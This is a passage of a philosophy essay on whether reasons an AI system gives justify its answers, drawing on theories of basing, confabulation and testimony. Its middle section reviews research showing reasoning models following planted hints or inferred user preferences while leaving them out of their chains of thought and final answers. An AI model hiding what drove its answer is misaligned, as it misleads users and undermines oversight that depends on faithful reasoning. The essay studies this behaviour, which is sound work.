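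The two sides disagree about another sort of student. Suppose a girl accepts sound proofs and rejects faulty ones with great accuracy, but can't say what is wrong with the faulty ones and has no idea that she is good at this. She judges only by whether a proof looks right to her. She is rather like Norman, and BonJour's verdict on him suggests that her beliefs aren't justified, but a reliabilist can count them as justified. Boghossian might too, since he allows that a person can make an inference without knowing which principle makes it valid, as long as the premises seem to that person to support the conclusion. Her ability to tell good proofs from bad ones is also part of what grasping a proof involves. An AI system might resemble her if its internal mechanisms tracked the subject well but it couldn't report how they worked.

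### Being justified and justifying

Citing a reason, as step 2 describes, is something people do, but justification is a property of their beliefs. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, complained that philosophers constantly confuse the activity of justifying a belief with the state of being justified in holding it. A man who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it's there, although he has done nothing to show that it is, or that he is entitled to think so. Alston argues that if justification required this activity, it could not be a condition of knowledge, because people know most of what they see without doing anything to justify their beliefs.

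The student can recite the proof, but when the teacher asks her why PR equals PQ, she can only repeat the line, so she fails at the activity of justifying the theorem. The proof still supports the theorem just as well. Alston treats the adequacy of evidence as a relation between propositions such that if one is true, the other is at least probably true. Her failure also doesn't show that her belief is unjustified, since the belief may have other support that she hasn't mentioned.

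Leite (2004), in *On Justifying and Being Justified*, thinks that Alston separates the two too sharply. Leite imagines someone who insists on a surprising claim, gives reasons that plainly don't support it, and has no satisfactory answer when someone points this out. Sticking to the claim would be dogmatic, and Leite concludes that a person is ordinarily justified only if she can defend her belief when asked under suitable conditions. The epistemologist Robert Audi, whom Leite quotes as an opponent, compares a believer who can't do this to a little child who has a good character but couldn't defend it against an attack. Jack seems to be on Audi's side, though Leite's "ordinarily" may allow an exception for him.

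Even if Leite is right, the student can be justified, because when asked why she believes the theorem, she can say that her teacher went through the proof with the class and that it is in the textbook. She understands that reason, and her classmate could give it too. She would be wrong only to present the proof as her own ground for the belief.

Most people are in her position with most of mathematics and engineering, and Hila builds a theory on this. Commuters who drive over a bridge rely on structural engineers, who in turn rely on equations they may never have derived. Hila argues that knowledge spread across a society in this way requires both internalist and reliabilist standards. Somebody has to understand the reasons in order to establish the truth, and reliable channels have to carry the result to everyone else. Because both can fail, Hila adds that people have a duty to apply the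 highest standards in their own fields and to keep checking their sources in the others.

On this account, language models are channels. Hila grants them a kind of "animal knowledge", the philosopher Ernest Sosa's term for knowledge that reliable processes produce without reflection on its grounds. Hila thinks they lack access to reasons, and to gain it they would need to be able to reflect on their own representations. The student is also a channel while she recites the proof, even if she recites it very accurately.

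Hila's claim that models only pass on what people have already justified is too strong for the systems of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra correctly solved physics problems that the specialists had first got wrong, so nobody had yet worked out the correct answers for it to pass on. Hila could reply that such a result becomes knowledge only when people can explain it, and the specialists did go back and correct their solutions. But it is still unclear how much justification the model's answer provided before then. The point about channels is more convincing. A community that has checked Euclid's proof can pass on the theorem with good support. The student benefits from this, but her classmate, who cannot recite a line of the proof, benefits just as much.

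### The version that survives

Step 2 is false if it means that a speaker who doesn't grasp her reason has no justification at all, because a teacher's word may give her some. It is also false if grasping a reason requires being able to explain it, as Jack's case shows. But a narrower version holds up. If a speaker couldn't tell the reason she cites from a bad one, citing it adds nothing to whatever support her claim already has.

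A reliabilist can accept this as easily as an internalist, since a speaker who can't tell a good reason from a bad one would have drawn the same conclusion from a bad one. It also has a sensible result for the patient with the blood test. She doesn't know why a high reading points to kidney disease, but she knows from her doctor that a normal one wouldn't, so she can use the reading as a reason.

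People often grasp a reason only partly. Ruth would probably notice the mistake if the system told her that ibuprofen might poison her by *lowering* her lithium level, but she might miss a subtler one. Justification comes in degrees, as Alston points out, and when Ruth repeats the kidney reason to her husband, it may lend her claim a little support, though less than it lends Nadia's.

This version of step 2 concerns how well supported the speaker's own claim is. It has no bearing on how good the reason is. If a boy who had missed the lesson followed every line of the student's recital, the proof would justify his belief in the theorem, even though it did not justify the student's.

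## Whether the reasons an AI cites are the reasons for its answer

A system could understand the reason about the kidneys and still not have answered Ruth because of it. It might have reproduced a warning that appears on many web pages, then added the mechanism because its training rewarded explanations. Steps 1 and 2 of the main argument use the system's lack of understanding to conclude, in step 3, that its claim gets no justification from the reasons it cites. A gap between the stated reason and the real one could support the same conclusion even if the system understood pharmacology better than any doctor.

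### Lehrer's lawyer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* (2002), philosophers generally think that a belief must be based on a reason to be justified, though that isn't enough. The obvious account of basing is causal. Carol's belief is based on the NHS warning if the warning made her believe it, or keeps her believing it. The warning also has to do this in the right way. Suppose she trips on a kerb while reading the NHS page on her phone, and the doctor who treats her ankle tells her not to take ibuprofen. Reading the page led to her belief, but the warning isn't her reason for it.

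Keith Lehrer challenged the causal account in 1971 with a story about a lawyer whose client has committed seven murders and stands accused of an eighth. The lawyer wants so badly to think the killer of all eight victims has been found that evidence alone can't persuade him otherwise. But he trusts tarot cards, and a reading convinces him that his client did not commit the eighth murder. He has also worked through a sound argument from the evidence, sees that it proves the same thing, and can recite it in court. Yet his belief depends on the cards rather than the argument. If he lost faith in them, he would go back to thinking his client guilty.

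Lehrer thought that this lawyer knows his client is innocent, because he has a proof and appreciates it. Bondy and Carter defend part of this verdict in *The Superstitious Lawyer's Inference*, arguing that the lawyer infers innocence from the evidence, since he considers the premises and takes them to support the conclusion. In their view, that is enough for his belief to be based on the evidence, even though the evidence has no effect on the belief. They do not claim that he knows, because he could too easily have ended up with a false belief.

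Defenders of the causal account can reply that the lawyer is in the same position as Carol when she believed her horoscope. His good evidence gives him propositional justification, but he lacks doxastic justification because he believes on account of the cards. Defenders can also question whether the story makes sense. If the lawyer accepts the premises and sees that they prove his client innocent, it is hard to see how he could fail to believe that his client is innocent. Perhaps he believed it all along and was in denial until the cards let him admit it. But then the evidence was causing his belief, and the case is no longer a counterexample.

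Philosophers still disagree about the lawyer, but someone listening to him can partly avoid the dispute. If a juror follows his argument step by step and finds it convincing, what he privately relies on makes no difference to her. Another juror can't follow the argument but is impressed by his apparent confidence. She is in effect trusting the cards, because he would have thought his client guilty if they had come out differently. She needs to know what caused his belief, however philosophers settle their dispute.

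### People also misreport their reasons

People can be wrong about why they believe something. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

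Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a made-up explanation. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* suggests that language models may do something with a similar structure. In *Confabulating Reasons*, the philosopher Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini proposes that confabulations are mostly attempts to justify an attitude, not reports on its causes. On that view, a shopper who is asked why they prefer a pair of stockings takes the question as a request for a good reason to prefer them, and supplies one. The reasons an AI system gives might likewise be an argument for its answer, in which case a reader would be wrong to take them as an account of how the system reached it.

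A claim can be sound even when the reasons given for it are not the ones that produced it, as happens in a good deal of ordinary human testimony. A doctor may recognise shingles at a glance and then list the textbook signs as if she had worked through them. Her diagnosis is no worse because she misdescribes how she reached it. The stockings are different, because people's choices were influenced by where a pair lay on the table, which has nothing to do with its quality.

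### The hint test

Nobody has a full, readable record of what produced an AI system's answer, so researchers can't simply compare its stated reasons with the real ones. They can, however, add something to a question that sways the system and then check whether the system mentions it. They usually test reasoning models, which write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. The test goes like this:

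1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to one of the wrong options, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers in which the chain of thought mentions the hint. Step 3 makes this a test of what the answer is based on. The model chose something else without the hint, so the hint is very probably part of why it now chooses C. A chain of thought that reaches C through chemistry alone omits the hint's influence.

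The best-known early result comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025). When a hint in the prompt had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space was not the cause.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports these figures and repeats the test on a larger scale. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of switched answers overall, but the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by kind of hint, from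 79.4% when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, to 53.9% when it was the professor's opinion, to 35.5% when it was a statement that the model itself had picked that option in an earlier conversation.

These numbers depend a lot on how the reasoning is classified. Young's main judge was another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. His other method first searched for keywords such as "professor" and passed only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. Its overall rate was 82.6%, 12.9 points higher than the judge's. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with 53.9% from the judge. A likely explanation is that a chain of thought can mention the professor without treating his opinion as a reason for the answer, and only treating it as a reason is relevant to basing.

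Young says the ranking of the models is stable across the two methods, but some models change rank considerably in his own results. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh according to the judge and first according to the word search. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% in his study, compared with 39% in the earlier one. To explain the difference, he suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies and that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment. It would therefore be a mistake to quote any of these figures as the share of AI reasons that are genuine.

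Ruth would normally read only the final answer, which is less likely than the chain of thought to mention a hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a hint. In 55.4% of them, words connected with the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B, one of OpenAI's open models, never used any of the words in an answer. The count is crude because it includes words like "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought may contain for other reasons. Even so, about two thirds of the final answers contained none of the words.

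### What an unmentioned hint shows

A chain of thought that omits the hint may still contain reasons that influenced the answer. The professor's opinion might have made the model look for arguments for C, find one that seemed good and answer C because of it. Students do this when a friend tells them the answer. But C is wrong, except on a few questions with faulty answer keys, so any argument for it must contain a mistake. The model had not settled on that argument before it saw the hint, so the argument alone does not explain well why the model changed its answer.

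The test also covers only situations that the researchers set up to mislead the model. The hints changed the answer in about 20% to 45% of runs, depending on the model, and the faithfulness rate covers only those runs. It doesn't measure how often stated reasons differ from real ones when nobody has planted a hint in the question.

Hints towards the right answer come closer to Ruth's case, since the advice she received was sensible. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints of both kinds. According to Young, the model reported 94.6% of the harmful hints and fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If that pattern holds more widely, an AI can give a correct answer with reasons that look fine and still omit something that helped to produce it. The study tested only one model, though, from early 2025.

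### Newer models and other tests

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including much newer and larger ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Each model answered questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and was given hints about what the user wanted to hear. Some hints stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history. The hints appeared either in the user's message or through a tool, as they might if the model had searched the user's inbox.

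The researchers then took the answers that followed the user's preference and checked whether the chain of thought stated a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the sign came through a tool. The second difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Gema and colleagues measured whether the reasoning reports such a decision, and did not test whether the reasoning caused the answer. Their rates are also not comparable with Young's, because a chain of thought can mention a preference without stating a decision to follow it. But the result suggests that Ruth could be misled without anybody planting a hint. If her assistant can read her emails and finds several complaints about doctors who overprescribe, it might lean towards "no" for that reason and tell her only about her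 kidneys.

For the leading closed models, most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) summarises them. Anthropic's internal tests keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that its reasoning is less faithful in some scenarios than that of an earlier model. So a model that can solve harder problems, such as the physics calculations on which GPT-6 Astra did well, doesn't reliably give more accurate reports of how it solved them.

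An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe much of what drives a model's answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a test in which other models tried to predict how a given model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved the predictions for every model in the study, removing between 11% and 36.5% of the errors that the predictors made without them. If the system that answered Ruth is typical, then what it said about kidneys is some guide to what it would say about naproxen. But most of the errors remained, and an explanation can accurately describe a model's general habits even if the reasons it gives did not lead to a particular answer.

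*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that the existing tests don't suit explanations that models give of their own answers. Many of those tests delete the words that an explanation names as important and check whether the answer changes. Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers less accurate, so someone who asks for the reasons may get a different answer from the one she wanted explained.

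Looking inside the model avoids some of these problems. In the preeclampsia experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, researchers suppressed an internal representation of the disease and the model's answer changed. This is good evidence that the answer depended on the diagnosis, and it doesn't rely on anything the model wrote about itself. Such experiments are still rare, and Ruth has no way to run one.

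### Advice that works for some other reason

In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Camilo Chacón Sartori studied a different mismatch, between the stated reason and what happened. In his first experiment, a model, mainly Claude Opus 4.5, tried to make ten small programs run faster. It read a few measurements from the hardware, stated what it thought was slowing the program down, and chose one of 12 adjustments to the compiler, the software that turns a program's text into instructions for the processor. In his second experiment, it tried to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by choosing among 24 changes to the settings. In both experiments, it had ten rounds and saw the result of each.

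With the compiler, 72% of the model's actions worked, but only 41% of its explanations matched the measurements. With the network, 60% of its actions worked and 90% of its explanations matched. Chacón Sartori suggests that a model tuning a compiler can rely on decades of written rules of thumb, which often work even when the reason can't be observed. When the model trains a network, the problem can be observed directly, but that doesn't show which remedy will help.

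The program jacobi-2d illustrates the first pattern. The model recommended vectorisation, which means having the processor handle several numbers at once. Its stated reason was that this would reduce cache misses, which occur when the processor has to wait for data that isn't in its fastest memory. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.17% to 22.18%, so fewer misses can't have been the cause. Chacón Sartori suspects that the speedup came from other features of the processor that he did not measure.

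He concludes that the model's outputs lack a proper basing relation, but the experiments don't establish this. For centuries people drained marshes because they believed bad air from the marshes caused malaria. Draining worked because it removed the mosquitoes. The belief about bad air was false, but it was still their reason for draining the marshes. Similarly, the model may have recommended vectorisation because it expected fewer cache misses.

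The failures with the network also don't show that the model's choices weren't based on its diagnoses. In one round the model correctly diagnosed that a change of training method had made the training unstable. It responded by capping the size of each correction to the network, and the network's error on held-out examples rose from 0.77 to 1.17. An engineer can choose a remedy because of a correct diagnosis and still choose badly. Testing whether the model's choices rest on its diagnoses would require changing a diagnosis and seeing whether the choice changes too.

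The study has other limits, several of which Chacón Sartori acknowledges. He puts the uncertainty in the explanation scores at 10 to 15 points. The two tasks differ in many ways besides how much the model could observe, and two tasks can show only that such patterns are possible. An appendix reports average success rates of 20% to 33% for compiler actions when he varied how many past rounds the model could see, and he doesn't reconcile these with the 72%. The compiler results do support the more modest point that good advice is weak evidence that the reason given for it is true, and this applies to Ruth.

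### Good reasons and operative reasons

It may be a mistake to ask for the system's real reasons. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) defend a view of this kind in *Justifiability and AI*. They distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of doing something, from motivating reasons, which move a person to do it. In one of their examples, John gives blood to find out whether he has a disease. This motivates him but doesn't justify his choice, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk. They argue that explaining a decision requires the motivating reasons, whereas justifying it requires only good normative ones.

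They compare an AI system to a trial judge whose decision is appealed. The appeals judge checks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound. She doesn't ask whether something else influenced him, such as a fondness for prosecutors from his earlier career. They conclude that people can trust a model that is reliable and whose decisions are justifiable, even if nobody can explain how it works.

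Babic and colleagues write about the moral justification of decisions, such as who should receive a donated kidney, and they doubt that machines should produce those justifications. But the distinction also applies to reasons for belief. Ibuprofen slows the removal of lithium, and that is a good reason to think Ruth should avoid ibuprofen, whatever caused the system to say so. This is a sound reply to anyone who dismisses the reason because the system wasn't sincere about it, but it doesn't address step 3, which is about how well supported the system's own claim is.

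The comparison with the appeals court also works less well for Ruth than it seems to. An appeals judge knows enough law to tell a sound reason from a bad one, but for the facts she usually relies on the trial court's findings, including which witnesses were credible. Babic and colleagues concede in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. They don't say why, but one good reason is that the trial judge's motives matter where the appeals judge has to trust him. If he was bribed, he might have shaped his findings of fact to fit the verdict, and nobody could tell this from reading his opinion.

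### When a mismatch matters to the hearer

Nadia is largely in the appeals judge's position, because she can check the reasoning step herself, however the system reached its answer. But she takes its word on one point, that ibuprofen slows the kidneys. If the system reached "no" first and then looked for support, it might have made that claim whether or not it was true. So the mismatch can matter even to her until she checks the claim in the FDA's label or another source.

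For Ruth, it depends on what the answer was based on. Suppose the system answered "no" because its training had included many reliable warnings about lithium and ibuprofen. Then its claim is well supported, though not by the explanation about the kidneys, and Ruth is wrong only about where the support comes from. She is like the patient of the doctor who recognises shingles at a glance. The mistake could still mislead her if she later asks about another drug. A system that had reasoned from the effect on the kidneys would probably warn her about naproxen too, while one that had reproduced a familiar sentence about ibuprofen might not.

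Suppose Ruth had written, "My sister is a nurse and says I shouldn't take ibuprofen with lithium. Is that right?" The system might have agreed because of the sister, and might have agreed just as readily if she had said ibuprofen was fine. In that case, it has only repeated the sister's opinion, with a paragraph about kidneys that makes it look like independent confirmation. Ruth should then be less confident in the answer than if the system had reached it independently. The hint tests show that models can be swayed like this on exam questions, but not how often it happens with advice as well documented as this.

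Ruth can try a small version of the hint test by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning her sister. If the answer changes, her sister's opinion probably influenced the first one. If it stays the same, the system can reach it without her sister's opinion, but Ruth still won't know whether the answer depended on the point about the kidneys.

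## Learning from speakers who lack belief or understanding

Suppose the system's answer really does get no support from the point about the kidneys, either because the system doesn't grasp it or because it answered for some other reason. Ruth misses out on that support only if step 4 of the main argument is also true. According to step 4, a hearer who takes the claim on the system's word cannot gain justification that the system lacks. Philosophers have debated a close relative of this step for decades, with human speakers in mind and mostly in terms of knowledge. They defend or attack the transmission principle, which in its usual form runs as follows, where p stands for any claim:

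> Necessarily, if a hearer believes p solely because a speaker told her that p, and the hearer knows p, then the speaker knows p.

The word "solely" matters. If a man guesses that it is raining and tells his wife, she can still come to know it by looking out of the window, but then she is not relying solely on his word.

The principle assumes that testimony passes knowledge on but doesn't create it. Graham and Bachman (2019), in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, compare a hearer who relies on an ignorant speaker to a customer who can't pay his bar bill and turns to a friend who is just as broke. Baggio points out that many philosophers think of inference in the same way, so that a thinker who doesn't know her premise has no knowledge to carry over to her conclusion.

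A weaker version of the principle allows for news that passes through many people. Michael Dummett required only that the first speaker in the chain know p, and the usual statement of his view adds that she must know it from a source other than testimony. Someone in the middle of the chain can then repeat p while disbelieving it, and the people after her can still come to know it.

Step 4 is about justification, specifically the support that comes from one particular reason. A speaker who gives other people knowledge she lacks would make step 4 less natural. But her case would refute it only if her hearers also gained support from a reason that did not support her own claim.

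### A teacher who rejects what she teaches

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey gave the best-known counterexample to the transmission principle, which Carter and Nickel (2014) quote in full in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Stella is a devout Christian who teaches fourth grade. Since early childhood she has believed in creationism and thought evolutionary theory false. She recognises that the scientific evidence against her view is overwhelming, and admits that she holds it on faith. She doesn't think she should impose her religion on her pupils, and she sees it as her duty to teach whatever the evidence best supports. So she writes reliable notes from reliable library sources and tells the class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She never mentions her own opinion, and the children believe what she tells them.

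On most accounts, knowledge requires belief, so Stella doesn't know what she has just taught. The children apparently do, because they learned it in an ordinary lesson from a well-prepared teacher. If people couldn't gain knowledge that way, few would know much science.

Robert Audi, who defends the principle, suspects that Stella would teach anything the school required. If so, the children are lucky that the school required something true, and their true belief isn't knowledge. If they have reason to think that the school requires only truths to be taught, they may have knowledge, but they aren't relying solely on Stella's word. Graham replies that if this kind of background trust ruled out learning from a teacher's word, almost nothing children learn in class would count as learned that way. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, responds to Audi's suspicion about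 Stella. She teaches what the evidence supports, so she would not teach that the Earth is flat even if the head asked her to. This is a good defence, but it depends on Stella having sound judgment about evidence.

### Whether anyone has to know first

Paul Faulkner accepts that Stella lacks the knowledge she gives her pupils, but he denies that she is its source. She learned about human evolution from people who knew about it, and their knowledge reached her pupils through her. If he is right, the case refutes the strict principle but not Dummett's version.

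Graham tried to close this gap with the example of Mr Jones, another creationist who teaches evolution out of duty and who has a sophisticated understanding of fossils. On a school trip, Jones finds a fossil, works out that it belongs to an extinct creature, and tells the children that the creature lived there millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, partly because he doesn't think the Earth is that old. Nobody told him about the creature, so if Graham is right, the children are the first people to know that it lived there.

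Carter and Nickel worry that Mr Jones isn't a practising scientist and doesn't follow scientific methods. They replace him with three brilliant, religious physicists. Each sets up a laboratory, expecting to show that a particle whose existence would count against their faith doesn't appear. One of them observes the particle and submits a paper to *Nature*. The journal sends the paper to the other two, who repeat the experiment and confirm the result. None of the three believes that the particle exists. Stella, who doesn't believe it either, then teaches the result in an optional physics course.

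Several details are meant to block objections that philosophers had raised against simpler cases. Any biology textbook says that humans evolved, so Stella might have learned that from someone who knew it, but no such source exists for the particle. She also chose the topic herself, so Audi can't object that she teaches what she is told to. Sebastian Kletzl had suggested that Stella is reporting what scientists say, much as a lecturer on Plato may state Plato's views without adding "according to Plato" each time. If so, she does know what she asserts. Carter and Nickel reply that pupils in a science class take the teacher to be describing the world, and that Stella knows this and doesn't correct them.

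Tyler Burge once held a view similar to Dummett's, but he now says that the knowledge in such cases belongs to the chain as a whole, even if nobody in it has all of it. Carter and Nickel suspect he is being dogmatic. They point out that a scientific instrument that displays its readings in words can give its users knowledge, and nobody insists that the instrument knows anything.

Burge's reply looks better if the question is about reasons. The three physicists ran the experiment, checked it and saw what it showed, so they lack only the belief. Stephen Wright uses this to argue that a speaker can pass on propositional justification, the good reasons available to her, as long as she speaks because of those reasons, whether or not she believes her own conclusion. These cases therefore give a good answer to anyone who distrusts AI systems only because they have no beliefs, but they don't answer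 step 4, because everyone who matters in them can follow the reasons.

### Bertha's deer

Lackey also describes Bertha, who suffered a head injury that left her prone to lying about the wild animals she saw. Her parents took her to a neurosurgeon, Dr Jones, who found a lesion in her brain and operated. He couldn't repair the damage, so he secretly made a second lesion that made her lies extremely consistent and caused equally consistent mistakes in what she sees, so that the two matched. Nearly every time Bertha sees a deer, she mistakes it for a horse, then lies and says she saw a deer. She also mistakes giraffes for elephants and reports seeing giraffes. Yesterday she told Henry that there was a deer nearby, and he believed her.

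The two faults cancel out, so Bertha's reports about animals are nearly always true. Lackey concludes that Henry knows about the deer, and that a hearer needs a reliable statement, whatever the speaker believes. She supports this with an opposite case. Jill has seen an orca and tells Phil so, but she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have said the same if she had seen nothing. Lackey thinks Phil doesn't come to know about the orca, even though Jill knows.

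If Henry does know, both versions of the transmission principle fail. Nobody told Bertha about the deer, and Dr Jones never saw it. Wright's amendment doesn't obviously help, since what Bertha sees gives her reason to believe she is seeing a horse.

Henry believes Bertha just as he would believe an honest witness. Defenders of the principle sometimes say that he is only using her words as a sign, as a farmer might use the behaviour of his cows to predict rain. But the farmer can do this because he has noticed a pattern in how his cows behave, and Henry doesn't know about the pattern in what Bertha says.

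Elizabeth Fricker and Faulkner object that in taking Bertha's word Henry assumes that she knows, and that nobody can gain knowledge by relying on a false assumption. The usual reply, which Baggio discusses, is a counterexample about a watch. A man whose watch reads 2:58 concludes that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. It is actually 2:57, but he surely knows that he isn't late. Baggio explains this by arguing that if the man discovered the error, he could fall back on the belief that it is about 2:58 and reach the same conclusion.

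This explanation doesn't help Henry much. If he discovered that Bertha thought the animal was a horse and was lying to him, he would have no reason to believe there was a deer, unless he also heard about the operation. Lackey can say that Henry simply believes Bertha, without reasoning from any assumption about her. I think the case remains doubtful, and it would be unwise to base a view about AI on it alone.

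Even if Henry knows, he learns only a fact. Charlie Pelling gives a simpler case that separates the fact from the speaker's reason for believing it. Farmer Fred, who constantly worries that Randy is trespassing, hears a rustle in the bushes and shouts, "Randy, you're trespassing on my land." An animal could easily have made the noise, but it was Randy. Pelling argues that Randy now knows he is trespassing, because he would hardly hear that shout anywhere except on Fred's land. Randy gains nothing from Fred's reason, the rustle. Similarly, Ruth might learn from the system that she should avoid ibuprofen without gaining anything from what it said about her kidneys.

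### Understanding why

People often ask a chatbot for reasons because they want to understand something, and knowing a fact isn't always enough for that. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett discusses someone who knows that faulty wiring burned down a house but has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Hazlett thinks ordinary speakers might say either that this person understands why the house burned down or that they don't. But the person clearly doesn't grasp how the wiring and the fire are connected, and Ruth lacks the same kind of grasp when she repeats the sentence about her kidneys.

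Pessimists, as Hazlett calls them, hold that a speaker can't pass on understanding in the way she can pass on a fact. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, compares gaining understanding to learning to score a penalty. A player can listen to the best advice and believe all of it, but he won't learn to score from the bench. Optimists reply that taking in a fact can be hard work too, because the hearer needs the right concepts and has to judge whether to trust the speaker. They add that understanding is sometimes effortless. Someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and a dog chewing a scrap of it understands at once what happened.

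Baggio formulates a transmission principle for understanding: if a hearer comes to understand something solely through what a speaker tells her, then the speaker understands it. This principle sounds even more plausible than the one about knowledge, because it is hard to see how anyone could explain what she doesn't understand.

Malfatti offers a counterexample. Lilith teaches science at a high school, and the principal asks her to give a seminar on climate change. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, understands them, and explains to her students in detail how greenhouse gas emissions warm the planet. The students regard her as an authority and believe her. Outside the classroom, Lilith denies that emissions are the cause. She is a fatalist who thinks the warming is natural and a cooler period will follow.

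Malfatti distinguishes understanding a theory from understanding the part of the world it describes. A person understands a theory if she meets six conditions:

- She knows which claims belong to it.
- She knows how those claims depend on each other.
- She can draw the right inferences from them.
- She can apply the theory to make predictions.
- She knows what the world would be like if the theory were true.
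- She knows which mechanisms, according to the theory, produce what people observe.

Lilith meets all six. On a trip to the Alps, she could point to a retreating glacier and say that it will be gone in about a hundred years unless emissions fall. But Malfatti denies that Lilith understands climate change itself, because Lilith rejects the best account of it without being able to show what is wrong with it. Her students learn the theory from her and, unlike her, believe it, so they come to understand something that she doesn't.

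One could object, as Faulkner did about Stella, that climate scientists already understood all this. Malfatti therefore adds another story, in which Lilith's sister Yael, who studies animal behaviour in India, tells her that rats in the south are multiplying and ruining crops. Lilith uses the theory to infer that rising temperatures and water shortages have been killing off the cats that hunt the rats. She is right, and nobody has thought of this explanation before. When she explains it to her students, they are the first people to understand what is happening to the rats.

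Malfatti concludes that speakers can bring about an understanding they lack, "provided that they properly understand the epistemic mediators involved", meaning the theories they use. Her argument therefore does not support the view that a speaker needs no grasp. Lilith could use her theory in a case that no book had covered, which is close to what Alison Hills requires for understanding why.

### HealthBot-X

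In an article in *Social Epistemology*, Baggio argues that AI systems belong with these teachers. He imagines a diagnostic program, HealthBot-X, that has learned from medical literature, patient records and clinical studies but has no medical beliefs. Tom has had muscle weakness, chronic pain and episodes of paralysis for over five years, and no specialist can explain them. His partner enters his symptoms, scans and history into the program. It suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder that causes stiffness and spasms, and recommends tests to confirm it, including one for anti-GAD antibodies. The doctors review what the program produced, form their beliefs about Tom "based solely on these outputs", and confirm the diagnosis. With treatment, Tom gets much better.

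Baggio claims that the cases of Stella, Lilith and HealthBot-X share a structure. In each, a receiver forms a belief merely because of information a sender conveys, gains knowledge or understanding, and has some basis for accepting what she hears, such as the sender's apparent reliability. He supports this by swapping the characters. HealthBot-X could teach Stella's biology lesson, and Stella could stand in for HealthBot-X if she could work with the medical data as it does. He concludes that the sender's beliefs and understanding don't matter as long as the sender does its job competently.

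Baggio also answers three objections. One is that the doctors learn about Tom's illness from the antibody test, not from the program. Baggio replies that raw data show nothing until someone interprets them. If a laboratory technician who deeply distrusts modern medicine wrote an accurate report on the test, nobody would deny that he had helped the doctors know about the illness. The doctors would also probably never have ordered the test without the program. In Baggio's view, the program alone gave them a basic understanding of Tom's condition, which the test result then deepened.

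Baggio argues that the doctors should gain knowledge from the program, because they would clearly gain it from a human expert who believed the same diagnosis and drew on the same reliable data. The remaining objection is that a program can't testify because it can't be responsible for its statements. Baggio suggests that people can judge the program by how well it performs its function, as they judge a heart by how well it pumps.

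His answer about the antibody test is the weakest of these. It shows that the program's suggestion was useful, but a suggestion can be useful without justifying anyone in believing it. A visitor who had just seen a documentary about stiff-person syndrome could have prompted the same test with a lucky guess. Sensible doctors treat the diagnosis as a possibility worth testing until the result comes back, which is presumably why the program recommends a test, and afterwards they have the result to go on. They also used their years of medical training to review the program's considerations carefully, so it is hard to accept that they relied on its outputs alone.

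A cleaner example would be a patient with no doctor or laboratory who believes the program only because it has nearly always been right. She may well know what is wrong with her, but she would know it because of the program's record, which would support a one-word diagnosis just as well as one with three paragraphs of reasons.

The comparison with the teachers has a deeper problem because Stella and Lilith lack only belief, while HealthBot-X, as Baggio describes it, also lacks understanding. Malfatti attributes the teachers' success largely to their competence, and says that both have mastered the theories they teach. Baggio recognises that the senders differ greatly internally, but argues that these differences don't affect what the receivers gain. A defender of step 4 will reply that that is the point in dispute. Because Tom's doctors are experts and Stella's pupils are children, Baggio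 repairs the analogy by imagining a rebellious genius, like the hero of the film *Good Will Hunting*, who presents a correct proof of a famous conjecture to an audience of mathematicians without committing himself to its assumptions. This repair has the same weakness, because the genius understands the proof better than anyone in the room, even though he doesn't believe it.

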